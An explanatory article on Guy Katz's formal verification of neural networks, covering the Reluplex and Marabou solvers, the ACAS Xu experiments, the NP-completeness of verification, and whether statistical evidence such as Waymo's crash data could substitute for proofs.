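# Guy Katz on proving that neural networks are safe

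## Who Guy Katz is and why he wants proofs about neural networks

Guy Katz is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His field is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as its designers intend. He is best known for applying it to deep neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition, self-driving cars and chatbots. According to the Young Academy of Europe, he took his first degree at the Open University of Israel in 2007 and his doctorate in 2015 at the Weizmann Institute, where David Harel supervised him. He spent 2016 and 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett at Stanford and joined the Hebrew University in 2018. The European Research Council (ERC) gave him a Starting Grant in 2023, and his industrial funders include Airbus and the Israeli defence company Elbit. Nearly all of his work on verifying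 networks is joint, including Reluplex (2017) and Marabou (2019), two programs that try either to prove a stated property of a network or to find an input that violates it.

### Networks, queries and answers

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. In the networks that Katz first studied, the fixed function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The unit is called active in the first case and inactive in the second.

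The running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) has one input, two hidden units and one output. In a network of this size with input x, the first hidden unit could compute max(0, x), the second max(0, −x), and the output their sum. An input of 0.3 then gives 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, and an input of −0.3 gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3.

A specification is an exact statement of what the network must do: a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the small network it might be "for every input from −1 to 1, the output is at most 1". The verification query turns the specification round and asks for a violation. Is there an x between −1 and 1 whose output exceeds 1? *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the general form:

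$$\exists x : P(x) \land Q(N(x))$$

Here N is the network, P picks out the inputs of interest, and Q describes the outputs that the engineer wants to rule out. For the small network the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means that no such x exists and proves the specification. If x is zero or more, the second unit is inactive and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit is inactive and the output is −x. In both cases the output is at most 1. If the specification is tightened to "the output stays below 0.5", the answer changes to SAT (satisfiable), and x = 0.7 is a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the specification.

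An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automates this kind of search. It takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and determines whether any values of the variables make the formula true. Reluplex is an SMT solver with the ReLU built in. A solver is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it can in principle settle every query, though some queries may take longer than anyone can wait.

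### The argument, from 2017 to 2026

Katz's reasons for wanting such proofs have hardly changed in nine years. They consist of four premises and a conclusion, most of which already appear in the opening pages of *Reluplex*.

Engineers are starting to use neural networks in systems where an error can kill. In 2017 the examples were self-driving cars and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. ACAS Xu's advice was stored in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, and 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. In his summer-school lectures, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Katz added that the logic was too complex to program by hand. He grants that networks often match or beat hand-written software, and asks what it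 would take to trust them. A more recent example is an airborne infrared wildfire detector from Elbit, studied in *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a paper Katz co-wrote. One network proposes suspicious patches of an image and a second scores them. Missing a fire is a more serious error than raising a false alarm because it can cost lives.

The second premise is that networks learn from a finite sample and can fail on inputs very close to ones they handle well. Developers expect a network to generalise, meaning to behave correctly on new inputs, but training does not guarantee this. Researchers have known since 2014 that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that such changes are usually easy to find. Katz named two ways this could do harm. Noise or damage could distort an input naturally, or an attacker could alter a stop sign so that a car's network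 mistakes it for a sign at a highway entrance. According to Katz, techniques for hardening networks usually work against known attacks until someone invents a new one. In the wildfire paper, Refaeli and colleagues describe a similar problem that involves no attacker. A detector's confidence should not fall as a fire gets brighter, but networks can violate even this natural expectation.

Neural networks are also opaque. With ordinary software, an engineer can review the code, restructure it, or write down invariants, which are conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. In his lectures, Katz says these techniques do not carry over to networks. In the Weizmann Institute's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (2017), he compared a network to a box of switches, each either on or off. A box with 300 switches has 2^300 possible configurations, about 2 followed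 by 90 zeros. If people could read a network's weights as they read code, they could look for faults that way as well as by running the network, and the case for automated proof would be much weaker.

That leaves testing, which covers only finitely many points. The developers of the collision-avoidance system had earlier relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues say this is not enough to show that the networks are free of faulty behaviour, because their inputs vary continuously. Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. A grid of 1.5 million points has only about 17 values for each of the five numbers. One simulated encounter passes through many points, so the real coverage was denser, but even a thousand times as many points would give only about four times as many values for each number.

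A finer grid does not remove the problem either. Adding three hidden units with suitable weights to the small network above can give its output a spike of any height between x = 0.5001 and x = 0.5003, while leaving every other output unchanged. Testing at every thousandth from −1 to 1 would miss the spike. A verifier given the same network would return SAT and a point on the spike.

Katz therefore concludes that engineers need machine-made proofs covering whole regions of inputs for safety-critical systems. In 2018 he argued that verification gives a stronger guarantee than testing because it holds for every possible input, and that although it takes much more computation, it is worth the effort, above all for systems like ACAS Xu. In the summary of his ERC project on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, he writes that the lack of formal guarantees is preventing the safe deployment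 of networks in critical systems and could endanger lives. He also concedes that the technology reaches only medium-sized networks, while real systems use much larger ones. A later project report on CORDIS puts more emphasis on institutions, presenting verification as a help to regulators and to future certification as well as to engineers.

Katz has said less about the large language models behind today's chatbots, though his homepage lists them among the systems he is particularly interested in verifying. The online bibliography *Guy Katz* includes a September 2025 paper on combining them with scenario-based programming, which builds software from separate descriptions of desired and forbidden behaviour. He also leads the Hebrew University's part in RobustifAI, a three-year European consortium of 18 partners with a budget of €9.3 million. When it began, the Hebrew University (2025) quoted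 him as saying that generative AI must operate safely, reliably and ethically, "especially when human lives and physical systems are involved". This applies his first premise to a newer kind of network. His published case concerns the correctness of software, not catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

### Could statistics do the job instead?

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if tests can never show that a system has no failures, it does not follow that anybody needs to show this. A critic can accept all four premises and reply that what matters is how often the system fails, which a large enough sample measures quite well.

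Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues make a careful version of this reply in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). Their practical objection is that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees, because each can handle only a limited number of neurons or of input dimensions changing at once. Verifiers already struggle with conventional programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons.

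The other part concerns the goal. Engineers of conventional safety-critical software can reasonably hope for a program with no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues think failures in a learned model are too easy to find for that hope to be realistic. If they are right, queries over broad regions of inputs will mostly return SAT, and the engineer will only confirm that the network is imperfect.

They propose to bound a probability instead:

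$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot O_p(x)$$

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, the term in square brackets is 1 when the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and O_p(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x occurs in service. G is then the chance of failure on a random demand, a measure that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 already uses. If n independent samples from the operational profile produce no failure, then G is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1.5 million encounters without a failure, that bound would be two in a million. This is a guarantee of a kind, though not the one Katz wants. Bensalem and colleagues still include formal verification, as a step to take after a search for failures finds none.

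This scheme depends entirely on O_p, the operational profile. The bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and Bensalem and colleagues themselves describe environments such as city traffic as open and changing. An attacker is a worse problem, because an attacker can deliberately choose a one-in-a-billion input every time. A proof needs no operational profile, because it holds for every input in its region, however rare and whoever chose it. I think this is Katz's best answer to the statistical proposal, and the point about imperfection doesn't defeat it as long as the network does behave correctly throughout the region.

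The practical complaint has held up better, though the wildfire study is some evidence against it because it concerns an industrial network rather than a toy one. Refaeli and colleagues asked whether any increase in a fire's intensity could push the detector's score below its starting value, with the background and fire pattern fixed for each query. The verifiers settled every such query in under five minutes, but each query varied only one number. When the team let four parameters of the sensor's blur vary together, verification became substantially harder, much as Bensalem and colleagues would have predicted. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* likewise describes all existing verifiers as practical only for relatively small networks.

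### Waymo as a test case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses crash statistics to make its public case for safety. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (WFTV, *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans*, 2026). Over roughly 50 million miles, the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

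These figures are evidence against any claim that only a proof can justify putting a network in charge of something dangerous. Given that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, they are also hard to reconcile with the statement in Katz's ERC summary that missing guarantees are preventing safe deployment. Crash counts, unlike a theorem about one network inside the car, directly show whether replacing human drivers with these cars reduces injuries on the roads they have been using.

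On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. There were no collisions or injuries, so these events don't add to the injury figures. A fleet can have an excellent average over hundreds of millions of miles and still have a particular, repeatable fault. This fault was repeatable, since similar incidents in May had led to a first restriction and corrective changes, and the department said the cars kept entering construction zones afterward.

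Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with the mileage figures in an interview with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles belong to versions that are no longer on the road. Proofs have the same weakness, since a proof covers only one set of weights and no longer applies once the developers retrain the network. But a team can rerun a batch of five-minute queries after every update, which it could not do with 270 million miles of driving.

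None of this shows that verification would have kept the cars out of the closure. California will lift its restriction when Waymo can show that its vehicles safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That requirement covers a class of situations, so it is closer in form to a specification than to an average. But the state has not asked for a proof, and a proof would need an exact statement of which sensor readings amount to a closed lane. Engineers can write such a statement for a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, and the argument from the limits of testing to the need for proof is strong there. But for a car that navigates by camera, the argument depends on specifications that engineers do not yet know how to write and on verifiers that can handle much larger networks.

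## How Reluplex and Marabou prove or refute a property

Reluplex turns a verification query into a list of constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. It returns SAT if it finds such values and UNSAT if it shows that none exist. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because the rest of the network is linear and the simplex method has solved systems of linear constraints efficiently since the 1940s.

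### From a network to constraints

Katz and colleagues represent each hidden unit by two variables. The first, b, is the weighted sum that comes in from the layer before. The second, f, is the value that goes on to the next layer. For the small network with input x and output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the linear part is

$$b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = -x, \qquad y = f_1 + f_2$$

and the ReLUs add

$$f_1 = \max(0, b_1), \qquad f_2 = \max(0, b_2).$$

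The query itself supplies bounds, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. (Katz and colleagues write that this network's output always equals its input. By the equations they print, that is true only when x is zero or more.)

The simplex method handles the equations and the bounds. It keeps a current value for every variable and adjusts these values until all the equations hold and every variable is within its bounds. At any moment, some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. When a determined variable is out of bounds, simplex swaps its role with that of a free variable that can change in the direction needed to bring it back. If no free variable can, the linear constraints have no solution.

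Simplex can't handle f = max(0, b), because the graph of that function has a bend at zero. One remedy is to try both sides of the bend for every unit. An active unit has b ≥ 0 and f = b, while an inactive one has b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and these conditions are all linear. But a network with n ReLUs then produces up to 2^n linear problems. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

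### The Reluplex loop

Reluplex puts off this choice for as long as it can. It lets b and f disagree for a while, much as simplex lets variables stray out of bounds, and repairs the disagreements along the way:

1. If a variable is out of bounds, repair it with simplex steps. If no repair is possible, the current branch of the search has no solution.
2. If every variable is within bounds but some pair breaks the rule f = max(0, b), change b or f so that the pair agrees. This can push other variables out of bounds, so go back to step 1.
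3. If one pair has already needed five repairs, split the query in two. The unit is active in one branch and inactive in the other.
4. If all the bounds and all the pairs hold, stop and answer SAT.

Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five repairs by experiment. With this limit, the search splits cases only on units that repeatedly need repair. The limit also guarantees that the search ends, because a network has finitely many units to split on.

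Reluplex keeps tightening the bounds on its variables during the search. For instance, if f₁ and f₂ are each at most 1, the equation y = f₁ + f₂ implies that y is at most 2. Once the lower bound on a ReLU's input b rises above zero, that ReLU must be active, so Reluplex doesn't have to split on it. In the experiments, Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs because the bounds settled the rest.

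Tightening also exposes contradictions. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the branch contains no solution and Reluplex undoes the latest split. Sometimes it can undo several at once. If eight splits are in force and the contradiction follows from the fifth, the last three played no part in it, so Reluplex drops them together instead of exploring their other branches. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the answer is UNSAT.

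### Two queries by hand

Katz and colleagues ask whether the small network can give an output between 0.5 and 1 for an input between 0 and 1. The search starts with all variables at 0.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Set f₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
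| Set b₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Set x to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Set b₂ to −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the input. Only one step repaired a ReLU pair, and Reluplex never had to split.

Now x can range from −1 to 1, and the output must be at least 1.5. No such input exists, because the output is never more than 1. Simple interval bounds can't show this. Both b₁ and b₂ lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, and these bounds only limit y to between 0 and 2.

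Repairs don't settle the query either. Suppose f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, which gives the required output of 1.5. Repairing the first pair sets b₁, and therefore x, to 1. But then b₂ is −1, so f₂ should be 0, and the output is too small again. Repairing one pair keeps breaking something else until the count reaches five and Reluplex splits.

The split gives the two cases worked out earlier, y = x if the first unit is active and y = −x if it is inactive. In both cases y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT. The interval bounds had allowed an output of 2 because they let f₁ and f₂ both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

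### The ACAS Xu experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks that were meant to replace the system's lookup table. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

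The first experiment compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries over two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Of the general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, while Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex. All eight queries had the answer SAT, so the experiment tested how well the programs find violations but not how well they prove that there are none.

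The main experiment covered ten properties that the networks should have. Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" to have the lowest score whenever an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, with both aircraft flying at no more than 400 feet per second. The times and splits below are totals over the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
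|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 | 52,080 |
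| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
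| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a narrower region than property 6: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Of the 171 runs, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. Katz gave the Weizmann Institute a more favorable summary in July 2017, saying that all the properties held "except for one, which was later fixed". He must have meant property 8, whose counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already shown. The team planned to fix this by retraining the network.

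His summary leaves out property 2, which failed on 35 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That judgement may well be reasonable, but it meant dropping the requirement after seeing the result. The summary also omits the five timeouts, which left property 7 and four cases of property 1 undecided.

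In the same interview, Katz said that his team had cut the 2^300 configurations of a network's 300 ReLUs to around a million. That is about the size of the hardest search that finished on a single network, which was for Property 6 and took 548,496 splits, or roughly 1.1 million cases at two branches per split. Reluplex still accounted for the remaining configurations. When it reaches a contradiction after fixing 50 ReLUs, it rules out all 2^250 settings of the other 250 at once.

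Katz and colleagues also tested adversarial robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and let every coordinate vary by up to δ. Around the first input, Reluplex found a change of advisory within δ = 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. Larger regions could take much longer to check. For the fifth input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. A stronger version of the property covers all inputs at once, and Reluplex checks it by placing two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the team managed this check only for small networks.

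### Marabou and a different search

*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presented a successor to Reluplex, written from scratch. Marabou has its own simplex solver, while Reluplex relied on an outside program. It also accepts other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several numbers. It uses the network's layered structure to derive bounds, whereas Reluplex derived them from one constraint at a time. Marabou can also spread the work over many processors. If a query runs out of time, it splits the input region and gives each piece a longer time limit.

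The first version of Marabou kept Reluplex's repair loop. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022), which Katz co-wrote, points out that this loop can cycle, because repairing a ReLU may break the linear constraints and the next simplex run may undo the repair, until a split ends the cycle. The paper proposes an alternative, DeepSoI, which adds up the errors of all the ReLU pairs and tries to reduce the total to zero.

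DeepSoI starts by replacing each ReLU with an over-approximation, a simpler description that allows everything the ReLU can do and possibly more. If b can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the replacement requires only that

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u\,(b-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. In the second query above, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so f₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so an output of 1.5 is impossible. This time the proof needs no split.

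If the query asks for an output of at least 0.9 instead, the answer is SAT, but the triangles also allow false solutions. One is x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.45. DeepSoI measures the error of each pair as

$$\min(f - b,\; f),$$

which is zero exactly when the pair obeys the ReLU. Here the two errors add up to 0.9. To reduce the total, DeepSoI provisionally labels each unit active or inactive, which makes the total linear, and has a linear solver minimise it. With both units labelled active, the total is (f₁ − b₁) + (f₂ − b₂). This equals y, so it can't fall below 0.9. With the second unit labelled inactive, the total becomes (f₁ − b₁) + f₂ = y − x, which reaches zero at x = 0.9. That input is a genuine counterexample.

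In a larger network, DeepSoI changes the label of one randomly chosen unit at a time. It keeps every change that lowers the total, and occasionally one that raises it, so it doesn't get stuck. After two rejected changes it stops, and the outer search splits on the unit that seems to affect the total most. The random search is good at finding counterexamples but can rarely show that there are none, so proofs still depend on bounds and splits.

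Wu and colleagues tried the method on 990 queries about networks that classify images or help steer taxiing aircraft, with an hour for each query. With the same rule for choosing splits, Marabou solved 463 queries using a plain linear solver at each stage of the search and 711 using DeepSoI. The new splitting rule raised the number to 730.

### Marabou today

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes version 2.0 of the tool, in which DeepSoI replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default. The other big change is to bound propagation, which computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. Version 2.0 repeats this whenever the search reaches a new branch and passes the tighter bounds straight back to the search. By default, it bounds each unit with linear functions of earlier units, so that shared terms can cancel as x did above.

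Splits now take less computation as well. Marabou introduces an extra variable a = f − b for each ReLU, with a ≥ 0. Lowering the upper bound of a to 0 makes the unit active, and lowering the upper bound of f to 0 makes it inactive. A split therefore only changes a bound and adds no equation, so the simplex engine doesn't need a slow rebuild. The developers measured that this cut the engine's running time by more than half.

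Marabou's developers compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, allowing one processor core and one hour per query. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 megabytes to 57. These figures compare Marabou only with its earlier version, on problems for which researchers had already used it.

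The encoding can also cover more than one step, as in one of the four applications, which checks whether a robot can get stuck in a loop. Researchers encode a copy of the robot's control network for each time step, link each action to the robot's next position, and require the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that other search methods missed, and researchers have also seen such loops in a real robot.

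Isac's tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (July 2026) outlines the current procedure. A linear solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If none exist, the branch is UNSAT. If it finds some, Marabou checks them against the ReLUs and either reports a counterexample or splits. The user supplies one file with the network and another with the property. The user can also choose among several splitting rules and have Marabou record a proof of an UNSAT answer. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the size of the network, which may be unavoidable because the problem is NP-complete.

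Katz's group is now trying to reuse more of what the search finds. Reluplex used a contradiction to undo splits without storing it for later. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) extend Marabou with clause learning, a standard technique in SMT solvers. If the search shows that unit 3 cannot be active while unit 8 is inactive, the solver stores that fact and never explores the combination again. With 90 minutes per query, Marabou's proof-recording mode solved 127 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. PICID solved 137, and 155 when it ran on 16 cores.

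*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries such facts over from one query to the next. To find the largest safe δ around an input, an engineer has to query a series of regions. A combination of active and inactive units that is impossible everywhere in one region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it, so Marabou can reuse the combinations it has already ruled out as the region shrinks. Across three tasks of this kind, the reuse made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

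## Why verification is hard to scale to large networks

Storing conflicts reduces the number of splits, but every method described so far can still end up splitting on one ReLU after another, and each extra level of splits can double the work. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which suggests that better engineering will never remove this problem entirely.

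A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

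The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. Each clause becomes a ReLU calculation:

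$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (p + q + (1 - r))\bigr)$$

This y is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 if all three are false. The network's output is the sum of the y values for all the clauses. For a formula with n clauses, the verifier must determine whether the output can equal n. SAT means the formula has a solution and UNSAT means it has none, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

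One difficulty is that a specification can confine an input to the range from 0 to 1, but not to the two ends of that range. If every variable is ½, each clause adds up to 1.5 and y is 1, so even a contradictory formula passes. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to force each input close to 0 or 1. It excludes nothing, as Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They replaced it with

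$$z = \max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

and required z to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the same error in a later version of their paper, so the theorem stands. It even holds for networks with a single layer.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the argument that verification belongs to NP. The original proof used the violating input itself as the evidence for SAT, but did not show that its numbers are short enough to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Fixing that list leaves only linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time for any family of networks with a fixed maximum number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have, although the constant factor can be enormous.

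The theorem is about the worst case. No known method is fast on every query, but many practical queries are easy. In the ACAS Xu experiments, which used networks with 300 ReLUs, the longest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 levels, depending on the property and the answer.

Soltanalian showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, exact verification remains hard on average after small random changes to all the weights. This result, which Wurm describes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), suggests that hard cases don't need weights as contrived as those in the 3-SAT construction. The randomly changed networks still differ from those that training produces, so only experiments can show how hard trained networks are to verify.

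Wurm proved that a version of backdoor detection is harder still. The problem is to determine whether some trigger pattern makes a network misbehave on every input in a set. Under another standard assumption, it can't be solved with any manageable number of ordinary robustness queries.

### What makes a query hard

Adding units can make verification harder because each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided may need a split. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) tested Marabou on networks that recognise handwritten digits. With its usual bounds, Marabou settled 97 of 100 robustness queries on a network with five layers of 100 units, but only 33 of 100 on one with eight such layers. The inputs could vary by the same amount in both cases, and each query had a time limit of almost four hours.

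A wider input region also leaves more units undecided. In the two-unit network from earlier, inputs from 0.2 to 1 keep the first unit active and the second inactive, so the network is linear over that region. Inputs from −1 to 1 leave both units undecided. This is why an ACAS Xu robustness proof that took seconds for a narrow region took hours for a wider one.

The number of inputs that can vary determines whether a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting on units. Halving the range of each input gives 32 smaller boxes for five inputs, but about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image. By default, Marabou's parallel mode divides the input ranges only when there are at most ten inputs, according to Wu and colleagues. Even a few more inputs can make verification harder, as happened with the wildfire detector's blur queries.

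The activation function also affects how hard a network is to verify. A verifier can divide a ReLU into straight pieces, but it can't do this with a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 along a smooth curve. The verifier has to enclose the curve between lines and keep tightening them. In Shmuel and Katz's experiments, Marabou with its usual bounds solved 174 of 272 queries on networks made of straight pieces, but only 28 of 72 on networks with sigmoids, multiplication or softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, and language models use it throughout.

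### Designing networks that are easier to verify

One response is to make the network itself easier to verify. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Kuper, Katz and colleagues recommended smaller networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as the ReLU. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. They also suggested removing unneeded weights and storing the rest with fewer digits, which also saves memory and electricity.

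An engineer can also divide one large network into a family of small ones. The developers of ACAS Xu did this because of hardware limits, and it happened to make each network easier to verify.

Kuper and colleagues acknowledged that a smaller network might be less accurate, but pointed to compression research in which networks shrank without losing accuracy. Their short progress report included no measurements of the trade-off. The approach suits a team that is building a controller for one purpose and can choose its design, but it offers little to someone who has to assess a large existing network.

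### Merging units into a smaller network

Abstraction verifies a smaller network in place of the original. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) built the smaller network by merging units so that its output is never lower than the original's. If the specification requires the output to stay below some limit, a proof for the smaller network also covers the original.

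Suppose two inputs range from 0 to 1, and two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) and max(0, 4x₁ − x₂). The output is their sum. The merged unit takes the larger weight for each input, so it computes max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), and its value is counted twice in the output. Because the inputs are never negative, the merged unit contributes at least as much as the two original units together.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the original network outputs 5 and the merged network outputs 8. If the specification allows outputs up to 8, the merged network is enough for a proof. If the limit is 6, the verifier reports this input as a counterexample. Running the original network on it gives 5, so the counterexample is spurious. The program then undoes a merge that contributed to the error and tries again.

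Merging two arbitrary units could lower the output and hide a violation. Elboher and colleagues therefore sort units by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether raising a unit's value raises or lowers the final output. They split any unit that fits no single class into up to four copies, so the 300 hidden units of an ACAS Xu network grow to as many as 1,200 before merging begins.

The method still helped in a test of 90 queries about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 20 hours each. Marabou solved 58 with abstraction and 35 without it. On the queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from 17.7 hours to about 17 minutes. Yet with abstraction, Marabou finally settled the queries on networks that averaged 385 units, more than the original 310 (counting inputs and outputs). Elboher and colleagues think these networks were easier to verify because many of the original units remained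 merged.

On 900 robustness queries, Marabou solved 805 with abstraction and 893 without, although abstraction cut the median time on queries that both versions solved from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. Repeatedly finding spurious counterexamples and refining the abstraction to rule them out can take longer than verifying the original network. These experiments used only the small ACAS Xu networks, so they don't show how well abstraction works on large ones.

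### Computing bounds on graphics processors

The most successful approach in recent competitions comes from other groups. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team based at the University of Illinois, relies on bound propagation and runs most of its computation on graphics processors. These chips quickly perform the large matrix multiplications that bound propagation requires, and they can process many branches of a search at once.

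α,β-CROWN bounds the output of an undecided ReLU with input b from above by the top edge of the triangle described earlier, and from below by the line αb, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every choice of α is valid, but some give tighter bounds on the network's output. The program improves its choices by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits on units and uses more adjustable numbers, the β in its name, to account for each split in the bounds.

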